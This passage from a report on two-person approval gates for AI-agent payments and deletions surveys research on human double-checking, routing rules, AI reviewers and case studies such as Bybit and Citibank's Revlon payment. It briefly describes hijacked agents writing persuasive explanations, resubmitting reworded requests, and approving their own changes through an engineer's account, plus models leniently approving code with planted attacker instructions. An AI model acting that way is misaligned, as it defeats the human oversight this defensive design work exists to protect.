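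Cymek and colleagues also cite a calculation by Sagan (2004), which assumes that each additional person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15 per cent through loafing. Groups of two or three are then more reliable than one person, but reliability declines in larger groups and eventually falls below one person's. The calculation depends on the assumed figure, but it is still a reason to doubt that a firm would get the full benefit of a 3-of-5 rule, in which each approver knows that four other people are looking.

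### Crews that relied on the same aid

Two attentive people can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same source. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) asked whether a second crew member reduces automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment on this question in detail.

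In it, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and recommended what to do. Over the session it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map in front of them were always right.

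On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, and telling participants in training that they must verify made no significant difference to either number. Participants who had learned in training about these two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

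The pairs in this experiment differ from a pair of approvers. The co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch for events, and could speak up but not block a response, because only the pilot pressed the buttons. The experiment also did not record how closely each person was watching, so, as Cymek and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell whether the pairs failed because they loafed or because both members trusted the aid.

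Either explanation is a problem for a gate where both approvers see the same card. An approver who reads "overdue invoice" and doesn't open the contract does what these students did when they followed the aid without checking the gauges. The result also suggests that printing "please verify the account number" on the card will achieve little. The evidence is somewhat better for a short training session with examples of misleading cards.

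### One check after another

One approver usually answers first, and the second may be able to see that answer before deciding. If the second approver does see it, the answer primes their decision and the check is not independent. Psychologists usually call this arrangement nonblinded, and call it blinded when the second approver does not see the first answer.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022) that tested whether it matters if a second checker can see the first checker's ratings. Participants had three tasks in simulated chemical production. One was quality control, which they did alone or as the first or second of two checkers. When the second checker could not see the first checker's ratings, neither loafed. Second checkers who could see ratings from a highly reliable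 partner did substantially less checking and detected fewer defects. They did not spend the time they saved on their other tasks, for which they alone were responsible.

In both experiments, the first checkers kept up their effort, and pairs found more defects than people working alone. So priming reduced the value of the second check but didn't eliminate it, a milder result than the one for people monitoring a machine side by side.

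Cymek then repeated the comparison without the competing tasks. About 60 people in each of two experiments searched 320 blurred images, modelled on breast X-rays, for the letter E. The letter appeared in only one image in ten. Participants sharpened each image bit by bit with the mouse, so the software could record how much of it they examined and for how long.

In the blinded experiment, people who believed they had a partner searched just as hard as people working alone. A person working alone found 40 per cent of the targets, and pairs found 71 per cent. Two solo searchers with unrelated misses would together find about 64 per cent, so the pairs did at least as well as the q² calculation predicts. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for a person working alone. Both increases are to be expected when a mark by either person counts, just as a refusal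 by either approver counts under a 2-of-2 rule.

In the nonblinded experiment, participants in second position saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped, as if the partner had become tired or distracted. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for people in first position, but this was not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds people spent when working alone. After the marks stopped, second searchers found an average of 3.1 of the nine remaining targets, and solo searchers found 3.2. Pairs found 67 per cent of those nine, close to the blinded result.

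Cymek formed these pairs by matching the results of people whose computers were not connected, and the second searchers never saw a real partner's work. The experiment therefore isolates what people do when they believe someone else is also checking, but it does not measure how two colleagues who know and trust each other behave.

Workload is the most likely explanation for the difference between the 2022 and 2024 results. Seeing a partner's ratings made people less thorough when they had other tasks, but made little difference when they had only one. The experiments also differed in other ways, so Cymek treats this as a question for further research. The head of accounts at the laboratory supplier has plenty of other work, so is closer to the busy participants of 2022. Hiding the first approver's answer until the second has decided takes almost no effort, and the 2022 experiments suggest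 that it helps. The benefit seems to be small in real breast screening. Cymek cites a Dutch study in which radiologists who could not see a colleague's findings had a slightly higher detection rate but also slightly more false alarms.

### Nurses who had to double-check

Hospitals have required second checks for decades, particularly for children's medicines, so their experience shows what happens to such a rule in daily work. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The observers recorded how each dose was checked. A reviewer who did not know how the doses had been checked then compared them with the patients' records to find errors.

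The hospital's policy required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses complied almost every time, but hardly ever in the way the policy intended:

| Second check, where required | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

In a primed check, one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, for example by announcing the dose and asking for confirmation. Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors among these doses. The odds of an error with the second check were 0.89 times the odds without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.21. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. The comparison group was also small, since only 231 doses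 lacked a full check.

This result is fairly good evidence that the hospital gained little from primed second checks. It is sometimes read as proof that second checks do not work, but it provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because 36 examples are too few.

The trouble was considerable. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

The second check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did one for about a quarter of them. Errors were less likely with these voluntary checks (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95) and potentially less serious when they occurred. One explanation is that nurses ask for a check when they have a particular doubt, and colleagues take the request seriously. But nurses also did these checks more often when they were not multitasking, so calmer working conditions may explain the lower error rate.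 Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that the observers recorded.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken these checks. The reasons are mostly practical: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, or no second nurse nearby. Nurses were less likely to double-check a medicine they gave often. In one study, junior nurses said they were reluctant to challenge senior ones.

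One of the studies, in a British children's hospital, broke the procedure into 15 steps, and nurses carried out 11 of them at least 90 per cent of the time. The main exception was calculating the dose independently, which they did in fewer than a third of cases. That step takes the most thought, and nobody can do it by glancing at a colleague's work. In a simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

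An approval gate could fail in the same way, with a log that shows two names beside every large payment even though neither person compared the account number with the contract. Zhao and colleagues note that many hospital studies would miss this kind of failure, because they count a recorded second check as compliance without assessing whether it was independent. Training, reminders and barcode systems that support audits all raised compliance in the studies they reviewed, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent.

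One of the reviewed studies suggests a sensible way to divide checks between software and people. Barcode scanners at two Dutch hospitals could complete five of the seven checking steps by comparing the medicine and the patient with the electronic record, which left nurses more time for the other two. At the laboratory supplier, software can compare an account number with the one on file more reliably than two tired people can. The approvers should spend their time on what the software cannot check, such as whether the equipment arrived.

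The wider medical evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2019) found 13 studies and rated three as high-quality. Only one of those three showed fewer errors with double-checking. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, agreed that good studies are lacking but still recommended using independent checks selectively. That is reasonable, because few of the checks in the hospital Westbrook studied were independent.

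*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients. If the second nurse accounted for the whole difference, that nurse let through about seven in ten errors. A second approver lets through the same share of the harmful requests that the first has missed in the first worked example above, where q is 0.4 and r is 0.5. The match is partly luck, since other values of q and r would fit as well. But it suggests that 0.5 is not too pessimistic a guess for r, and that a firm will expect too much of a second approver if it assumes the two approvers' mistakes are unrelated.

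### When a second checker helped

People's beliefs about their partner also seem to matter, as do expecting individual feedback and working without seeing the other person's answer. Cymek describes an experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997) in which participants looked for errors in a document that somebody else had already reviewed. Participants spent less time and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but did not slacken when the reviewer was less reliable.

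Experience of a partner's work also seems to matter more than the partner's reputation. In a study by Bertović (2016), people inspected images of a copper component for flaws after a colleague had done so. The colleague had found only 66 per cent of the flaws, and everyone could see this. People who had heard that the colleague was highly experienced did as well as those who had not. Approvers who never learn of their counterpart's mistakes have no such reason to stay alert. A firm could tell both approvers whenever either of them wrongly approves a request, including a test request placed in the queue on purpose.

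The type of mistake matters too. NursingCenter (2019), summarising the same studies as Koyama and colleagues, reports that double checks caught more wrong vials than single checks did. They also caught more errors in doses based on a patient's weight, but that difference was not significant. Anyone who reads the label can spot a wrong vial, but finding a wrong dose requires repeating the calculation. By analogy, a second approver should be good at spotting a payment to the wrong company, but may be little help in catching an otherwise correct invoice for goods the firm never ordered, unless they look up the order.

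Cymek concludes that two checkers are most worthwhile when one person's detection is well below what the task needs, a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, and the checkers have no competing tasks. An €84,000 payment to a new account easily meets the second condition, because wrongly refusing it leads to a phone call and perhaps a day's delay. For a €320 invoice, the harm from the two errors is much closer, and a second approver would hardly be worth the time. The nurses' voluntary checks also suggest using second approvers selectively. A request for two-person approval is more likely to get somebody's full attention if such requests are rare.

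### From control rooms to AI agents

None of these studies involved people approving an AI agent's requests, and some of the differences between the two settings make the results look too optimistic. The tasks with the simulated plant and the medicine vials had no adversary, but a hijacked agent can write whatever explanation is most likely to satisfy both approvers, which increases q and r together. Laboratory participants also worked for about an hour and had no reason to fear offending a colleague, whereas an approver may hold the job for years and may annoy someone more senior by refusing a request.

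Other differences favour the gate. Participants in the plant simulation had five seconds to begin checking a diagnosis before it disappeared, but an approval request can wait while somebody phones the supplier. The paired participants also had the same training and looked at the same screens, whereas a firm can choose approvers who know different things. The head of accounts knows which bank details are on file, and the budget holder knows whether the centrifuge arrived. If each checks what they know best, their mistakes should overlap less than those of two students doing identical work. The rules for choosing approvers and keeping them separate can therefore matter as much as the number of signatures.

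People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) examined social loafing in teams of people and robots, and Cymek's later article treats it as a real possibility in such teams. If the laboratory supplier has an AI model screen each request and shows approvers the verdict, the model becomes a first checker with an excellent record. In the 2022 experiments, a first checker like that led people to check less.

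The studies also measured only how well people catch mistakes, not how many dishonest payments a manager never attempts because someone else would have to approve them. This deterrent depends less on careful reading, since even an inattentive approver might ask an awkward question, and the manager cannot know in advance which requests will prompt one.

For mistakes, a firm can measure its own values of q and r instead of using values from a simulated chemical plant. It would show both approvers the same harmful test requests, then count how many each approves and how many both approve. If each approves 40 out of 100 and both approve 28, r is 0.5. If both approve 38, r is about 0.92, and the second approver stops only two of the 40 that the first approves.

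## Choosing approvers and routing requests to them

If the laboratory supplier requires two approvals for an €84,000 payment, it also has to decide whose approvals count, who receives each request, and what happens if an approver refuses or is on holiday.

### Whether the requester counts

GitHub, a site where programmers store code and review each other's changes, had to decide who could approve changes written by its AI agent, Copilot. Many projects accept a proposed change, called a pull request, only after someone other than its author has approved it. When Copilot is the author, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* requires a reviewer other than the programmer who assigned the task. An earlier version of GitHub's instructions stated more explicitly that this programmer could still approve the change, but that the approval wouldn't count towards the required number.

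The payments company Stripe doesn't let users approve their own requests, but it treats an agent with its own access key as a different actor from the account's administrator (*Set up two-party approvals*). A business with only one person on its account can therefore require that person's approval for its agent's payments.

Stripe's rule gives the owner of a small business, who may have no colleague to ask, a chance to catch an agent that has made a mistake or been hijacked. In a larger firm, the same rule could let requesters approve their own requests by sending them through the agent. The laboratory supplier should follow GitHub and require two approvers besides the requester.

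That only works if the software can tell who the requester is. For a scheduled task, the requester should be whoever set up the schedule or last changed it. If one agent hands a task to another, the requester should be the person whose instruction started the chain. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that separation of duties turns into self-approval where agents can approve one another.

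The software also has to verify that a person, and not that person's agent, cast the vote. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of code changes at a fintech startup, found 57 changes that an agent had built and an agent had approved using an engineer's account, which the record showed as two people checking each other.

How much a stronger login helps depends on where the proof of identity arrives. In February, AWS (2026) began emailing approvers a six-digit code that they must enter to vote, so that an administrator who resets an approver's password can't vote in their place. An agent that reads the approver's email could still find the code. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter from Google's book on secure systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues suggest confirming very risky operations on a separate, hardened phone, because an attacker who breaks into one office computer can often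 break into the rest. A phone that the agent can't reach would suit the laboratory supplier too.

### Different knowledge and different managers

Both approvers need to understand what they are approving. A NIST control on system changes, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires two people with the skill to tell whether a change is correct and makes both accountable for it. But two people with the same skill tend to miss the same things, so it's better if each can check something the other can't, as the head of accounts and the budget holder can for the €84,000 payment.

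The approvers should also have different managers. If both report to the finance director, the director could decide both votes. Neither approver should report to the requester or to the other approver. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals. But a referral may come too late if the money has already been sent, so approvers at the laboratory supplier should be able to refer a request before they vote.

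Everyone else in a firm ultimately reports to the chief executive, so when the chief executive makes a request, one of the approvers should be a board member or someone else whose job doesn't depend on the requester.

Meta built software that suggests reviewers for code changes and trained it on past reviews. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most important factor in its suggestions was how long a candidate had recently spent looking at changes by the same author. Such a system finds people who know the work, but it also tends to send requests to the requester's usual colleagues. A firm that copies it for an approval gate should first exclude anyone who is too close to the requester.

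### Whether approvers see each other's answers

The experiments on checking suggest that approvers should decide without seeing each other's answers, especially when they have other work to do. Some products send requests through a series of steps, which can reveal earlier answers even if they aren't displayed. Infisical, which makes software for protecting digital keys, gives the example of one approval from a team lead followed by two from the security team. If the request moves on only after the first approval, the security team knows when it receives the request that the team lead has approved it.

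The laboratory supplier should send the request to both approvers at once and show neither answer until both have voted. One approver will sometimes review a request that the other rejects. The supplier could avoid this by sending the second approver only the requests that the first had approved. But at the approval rates in Hossain and colleagues' study, where one person approved about 86 per cent of legitimate requests, that would spare the second approver only about one legitimate request in seven.

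A firm that buys its approval software should check what approvers can see before they vote. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* lists the approvers' responses and response times among the details of each request. If these are visible during voting, the second approver can see what the first decided and how quickly.

### Refusals and second attempts

Under an M-of-N rule, a refusal may have no effect. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* gives an example in which a request goes to five approvers and needs three approvals. The operation runs as soon as the third approval arrives, even if the other two approvers have refused or are still reading the request. Stripe's rule is simpler, because one denial discards the action.

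For actions in the two-approver tier, one refusal should stop the action. The person who refuses may be the only one who phoned the supplier, and counting votes would discard what they learned. This rule also produces many mistaken refusals. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe, about 97 per cent of the requests refused under two-approver review are legitimate, so staff will soon treat a refusal as a nuisance.

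Sending the request to new approvers then gives an unsafe request another chance to pass. In that example, each new pair has a 5.9 per cent chance of passing it, so the chance that at least one of ten pairs passes it is about 45 per cent. An agent can resubmit a request many times and reword its explanation each time, whereas a person might be too embarrassed to ask ten times.

A resubmitted request should therefore go back to the same two approvers, with the reason for the earlier refusal and a note of what has changed. Seeing a colleague's objection will make the other approver more cautious, possibly too cautious, but a delay is better than risking €84,000. The software should recognise a resubmission by its invoice number, payee and amount, since the agent can easily change the description.

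An approver can also be wrong or stubborn, so requesters need a way to appeal. If one approver still objects after the second attempt, a director who doesn't manage the requester can read both opinions and approve in the objecting approver's place, giving written reasons. The payment still has two approvals. If both approvers object, the request fails and can't be appealed.

An approver who doesn't understand a request should be able to resign from it instead of approving or refusing it. Reviewers at Meta can resign from a review if they don't feel qualified to do it. At the laboratory supplier, a resignation, unlike a refusal, would send the request to that approver's deputy. The firm should track how often people resign, because resigning is also a comfortable way to avoid refusing a senior colleague.

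### Why "any two of ten" picks the quickest

A firm could send every request to ten approvers and act once any two have said yes. Somebody would nearly always be available, but the people who answer first will often be those who check least. Two people who each take ten seconds to click "approve" on a phone between meetings can release a payment before a third, who spends twenty minutes checking the contract, finds that the account number is wrong.

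Suppose two of the ten approvers always answer within a minute and approve 80 per cent of harmful requests, while the other eight take longer and approve 20 per cent. Under an "any two of ten" rule, a request goes through once the two quick approvers have both approved it. If their mistakes are independent, at least 64 per cent of harmful requests get through. If the software instead picks two people at random and waits for both, it picks the two quick ones on average once in 45 draws, and about 10 per cent of harmful requests get through. These numbers are invented, but the gap would remain whenever the quick approvers are also the careless ones.

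Asking a group can also delay a response, because each member may assume that somebody else will answer. Rigby and colleagues tested a remedy in a randomised trial at Meta with about 12,500 people who submitted code changes. When someone had asked only a team for a review, the software assigned it to one of the three most suitable people, chosen at random. Changes spent 11.6 per cent less time in review, with no significant change in how long reviewers spent looking at them. The trial didn't measure how many faults the reviewers caught, so it is mainly evidence that naming a person reduces delay.

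Whether to name an approver or draw one at random depends on who knows enough to judge the request. If only the head of accounts and a deputy know the supplier records, drawing a name from the whole firm would make no sense. In another Meta trial, the software ranked less busy reviewers higher in its suggestions, and authors often passed over the top one if that person lacked the right expertise. When several people are equally qualified, a random draw is better, because it spreads the work and a dishonest requester can't know in advance whom to win over. NIST suggests rotating approvers for much the same reason.

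The requester shouldn't choose the approvers in either case, and neither should the agent, which could learn who refuses least.

### When nobody answers

Silence should never count as approval. AWS treats a request as rejected if it goes unanswered for 24 hours, while Stripe lets one wait for 14 days. A payment may no longer be appropriate after two weeks, because the supplier may have cancelled the order or the requester may have left the firm. AWS reduces this risk by checking, after a request is approved, that the requester still has permission for the operation.

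If an approver is absent, the request should pass to a deputy before the deadline. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and recommends setting the number of approvals below the size of the team, so that one absence doesn't block a request. Naming a deputy also prevents this, without letting whoever answers first decide. The deputy has to meet the same conditions as the absent approver, including having a different manager from the other approver. Approvers who go on holiday shouldn't lend their login to a human or AI assistant.

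AWS's guidance for AI agents, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, recommends sending unanswered requests to secondary reviewers or falling back to a safe default. Doing nothing is the safe default for a payment or a deletion, but it may not be for a security fix, which is a good reason to give security fixes short deadlines and on-call deputies.

Approvers can also become unavailable without anybody noticing. AWS classes an approver as inactive after two or more unanswered requests, and AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test requests that show whether approvers can be reached. Finding out late can be a problem because changes to the team need the team's own approval. AWS's *Troubleshooting* describes teams with too few active approvers left to approve anything, including replacing the missing ones. The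 laboratory supplier can avoid this by appointing deputies while all the approvers are still available, and by checking the list of approvers whenever somebody changes jobs.

### Emergencies

If an attacker is copying customer records at three in the morning, the on-call engineer can't wait for a deputy to approve a response and needs an emergency override. But an override that one person can use at will lets that person bypass the approval requirement.

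Emergency access can still require a second person's approval, as it did for Google's most critical services as of June 2024. Staff asking for access to sufficiently sensitive services had to cite an ongoing emergency, and temporary access typically lasted less than a day. The exception is a lockout, when the normal login systems have failed and nobody can approve anything. Google keeps access keys for lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything the person using them types.

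Barrett and colleagues add that few people should have the override, that someone should monitor every use, and that the responsible teams should test it regularly. NIST recommends disabling emergency accounts automatically after a fixed time. It exempts accounts of last resort because they have to stay available, so those need physical protection instead.

At the laboratory supplier, the on-call engineer could act with approval from one on-call manager instead of the usual two approvers. This override would cover only steps that contain the damage, such as cutting off a server or withdrawing access, and would expire after two hours. The agent could never invoke it. A safe would hold a sealed key for use in a lockout.

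Payments would have no override, because paying an invoice late leads only to a fee and an apology, and fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent.

Somebody else has to review each use of the override afterwards, preferably the next working day. Barrett et al. recommend that close colleagues review emergency access, since they know the work well enough to notice if someone keeps opening a system they don't need. A central team is better at spotting an attacker who moves between departments. The laboratory supplier is small enough to have one engineer and one person from outside engineering review each use together, neither of whom should have used the override. NIST's control on separation of duties, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, also keeps the people who manage access from managing the audit records, because they could otherwise erase the evidence. If the same emergency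 keeps recurring, the firm should build a normal procedure for it.

### Whether an AI reviewer may be one of the parties

Some organisations already let an AI reviewer count as an approver. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot's approval can count towards the number of approvals a project requires. The feature is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and the approval lapses if anyone adds to the change.

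AI reviewers are appealing because they are fast. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human approval of code with an AI agent's sign-off, partly because programmers sometimes wait days for a colleague to find time. An AI reviewer is also available at night and doesn't get bored when checking many invoices in a row.

Some of the best evidence for using AI as a second reviewer comes from medicine. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the other group, AI sorted the scans into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Screening detected 80.5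 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. Radiologists had fewer scans to read in the group with AI.

This is strong evidence that AI can take over part of a second checker's work. But at least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never cleared one alone. Unlike a tumour, a hijacked agent can also adapt its explanation to get past an AI checker. And the AI in the trial hadn't produced the scans it was judging.

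An AI reviewer may well be judging the work of a similar AI. GitHub (2026), for example, lets Copilot review pull requests written by Copilot's agent. If the two run on the same model, a misunderstanding that leads the agent to propose a bad change may also lead the reviewer to accept it, a severe case of correlated errors. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a further problem in ten since-superseded models, which judged an action more leniently when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instruction. Starting a new conversation for the review avoids that leniency, and a model from another developer may have different blind spots, but a misleading invoice can still fool both the agent and the reviewer.

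A more basic objection to AI reviewers is that an administrator who can edit both the agent's instructions and the reviewer's can propose a payment and get it approved without anyone else knowing. A better model wouldn't help, because the administrator could tell it what to accept. A similar problem existed before AI reviewers, when programmers could use automated scripts to approve their own changes. GitHub (2022) added a setting to prevent this, but left such approvals allowed by default to avoid breaking existing projects.

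The laboratory supplier should therefore let an AI reviewer refuse a request in the two-approver tier, but shouldn't count its approval as one of the two. It can also have the reviewer send a borderline request to a second approver, which is close to what the AI did in the Swedish trial, as long as the reviewer can never remove an approver. The software should hide the reviewer's verdict until both approvers have voted, so that they don't rely on it. For a €320 payment to an account on file, the firm could reasonably accept an AI reviewer instead of a person if a fixed limit caps the total and the purchasing manager can't change the reviewer's instructions.

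### A routing rule for one payment and one deletion

The payment is for the €84,000 invoice. The agent may not delete the live order database, so the deletion is of the old copy that engineers kept when they replaced the database a month ago. Deleting that copy can't be undone and could lose orders, so it needs two approvers.

In both cases the software sends the request to the two approvers at the same time and hides each answer until both have voted. Neither approver may be the requester or report to the requester, and the two must have different managers. One refusal, including one from the AI reviewer, stops the action. The requester may resubmit it once, to the same two people, with the reason for the refusal attached. If one of them still objects, the finance director may approve in that person's place, with written reasons. If both object, the request is dead. The remaining details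 differ:

| | Paying the €84,000 invoice | Deleting the old copy of the order database |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Purchasing manager | Engineer who scheduled the deletion |
| First approver | Head of accounts, who compares the bank details with the signed contract | One of three other database engineers, drawn at random, who checks that the new database is complete and its backup works |
| Second approver | Budget holder for the order, who checks that the equipment arrived | Head of customer orders, who checks that no dispute or audit needs the old records |
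| If an approver is away | A named deputy takes over after one working day | Another of the three engineers, or the deputy head of customer orders, takes over after two working days |
| If nobody answers | The request expires after three working days and the invoice stays unpaid | The request expires after five working days and the copy stays |
| Emergency override | None: the firm pays late | None: the firm buys more storage |
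| Later review | An outside accountant checks a sample every quarter | An engineer from another team checks every deletion within a week |

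## Payments that every required approver signed by mistake

The two approvers of the laboratory supplier's €84,000 payment know different things, have different managers and can't see each other's votes. Both could still approve a payment that neither intends if the information they share is false or they misread it in the same way. In each of the three cases below, every required approver signed, apparently in good faith. None involved an AI agent.

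### Citibank and Revlon's lenders, August 2020

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. The bank's "six-eye" procedure required three people for this kind of transaction. A maker entered the payment, a checker reviewed it, and an approver made a final check on the work of both. These facts come from the federal appeals court ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2d Cir. 2022), whose account of them follows Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 trial opinion almost word for word.

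On 11 August 2020 the maker and the checker were employees of Wipro, an outside company based in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. They had to pay Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest (Lake, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, 2025). But a few lenders were swapping their part of the loan for a new one, and the easiest way to record the swap in Flexcube, the bank's payment software, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off. The interest would go to the lenders, and the principal, about $894 million, would go to a "wash account" inside the bank.

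Flexcube sent money out of the bank by default. The maker entered the internal account in the PRINCIPAL field. According to Furman's opinion, the bank's manual also required it in the FRONT and FUND fields, which the maker left unchanged. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's commentary, *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, reproduces the screen, which plainly shows that the user directed the principal to an internal account.

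Furman found that all three people believed setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough. Before the last step, Flexcube warned that funds would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include an amount and was easy to dismiss because the interest was supposed to leave.

Flexcube then wired the lenders about $900 million. Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to return more than $500 million. The loan wasn't due for another three years, and Revlon's finances looked so bad that shares in the loan were trading at 20 to 30 per cent of their face value. Furman ruled in February 2021 that these lenders could keep the money. In September 2022, more than two years after the payment, the appeal court overturned that ruling and sent the case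 back to the trial court. It held that the lenders had notice of the mistake and had no right to repayment yet.

The three-person check failed because all three people had the same wrong idea of how the software worked. The check was good on paper, since the final approver was senior, worked on a different continent from the other two, and had a different employer. The screen accurately showed what the maker had typed, but each reviewer misunderstood what Flexcube would do with it. The total about to leave the bank would have exposed the mistake, because it was more than a hundred times the interest due.

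### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept much of its ether, a digital currency, in a "cold wallet" for long-term storage. Transfers out required M-of-N approval, and the wallet's software counted the signatures.

On 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign a transfer, according to a New York Times article reprinted as the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). Zhou signed last. All the signers used a web interface from Safe, which provided the wallet software, and it displayed the right destination. In a livestream two hours after the theft, Zhou said he had also checked that the web address was Safe's own, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

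Bybit's executives believed they were approving a routine transfer of ether between two of the company's wallets, and such a transfer was scheduled. But intruders had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe and used it to alter what the executives saw. Their signatures instead gave the intruders control of the wallet. In an update that day, Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

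According to both companies, the break-in happened at Safe. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which promotes the wallet software, reported that the compromised machine led to a "disguised malicious transaction", and that outside researchers had found no flaw in the wallet's contracts or source code. Bybit said in a press release on 27 February that two forensic firms had found no sign of intrusion in its own systems. The approval rule worked as designed on genuine approvals, and nobody broke the cryptography that counts the signatures, as *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) points out.

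About thirty minutes after Zhou signed, the chief financial officer called to say that all the ether was gone. By September 2025 the thieves had turned all of it into ordinary money, according to the MSMT, a group of 11 governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea. Bybit covered its customers' losses.

It is less clear how far the signers were to blame. Zhou signed with a separate hardware device that had its own screen, and admitted not checking the transaction there. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the signers "blindly signed". That seems harsh, because although the device gave them a second source of information that the altered web page couldn't control, the values it received were in a code that gives a human reader no context. According to *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, most users would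 have found the change nearly impossible to detect. A fourth executive with the same device would probably have signed too, but an engineer who could decode the values might have refused.

Outside analysts mostly recommend measures that give approvers a different source of evidence, or time to consult one. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests simulating a transaction before anyone signs, checking its raw data outside the interface, and delaying large withdrawals, but it does not recommend more signatures. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026), an analysis of major thefts, does not recommend more signatures either, and lists the lack of independent verification before approval among Bybit's weaknesses.

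In April 2026, thieves took about $280 million from the trading platform Drift (Garcia, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, 2026). According to the security firm BlockSec (2026), they had induced two of Drift's five signers to approve harmful changes in advance.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, April 2024

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, also required a second official to check each payment that staff entered by hand before the bank processed it at the start of the next business day. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, describes how both the employee who entered a payment and the official who checked it passed an impossible sum.

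Four payments totalling $280, meant for a customer's escrow account in Brazil, were stuck in the bank's system after a sanctions check. The technology team told the payments employee to enter them through a backup screen that staff rarely used. The screen's amount field was already filled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. Presumably both the employee and the second official thought they were handling $280. The report doesn't describe what the second official looked at, so that person may have misread the same screen or barely checked at all.

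Citigroup credited a customer with $81 trillion. Ninety minutes after the entry posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

The third employee caught the error that the second had missed, probably because they were looking at different evidence. The second official was checking one payment before it went through, while the third was looking at balances, which reflected what the bank's systems had actually done. A person could see that the balances were wrong without understanding the backup screen.

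The circumstances were also unusually favorable. A Citigroup spokesperson told Lake that the error was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts, that a payment of that size could never have gone out, and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. An $81 trillion error is also hard to overlook, while one of €84,000 might have gone unnoticed in a large bank's balances for weeks.

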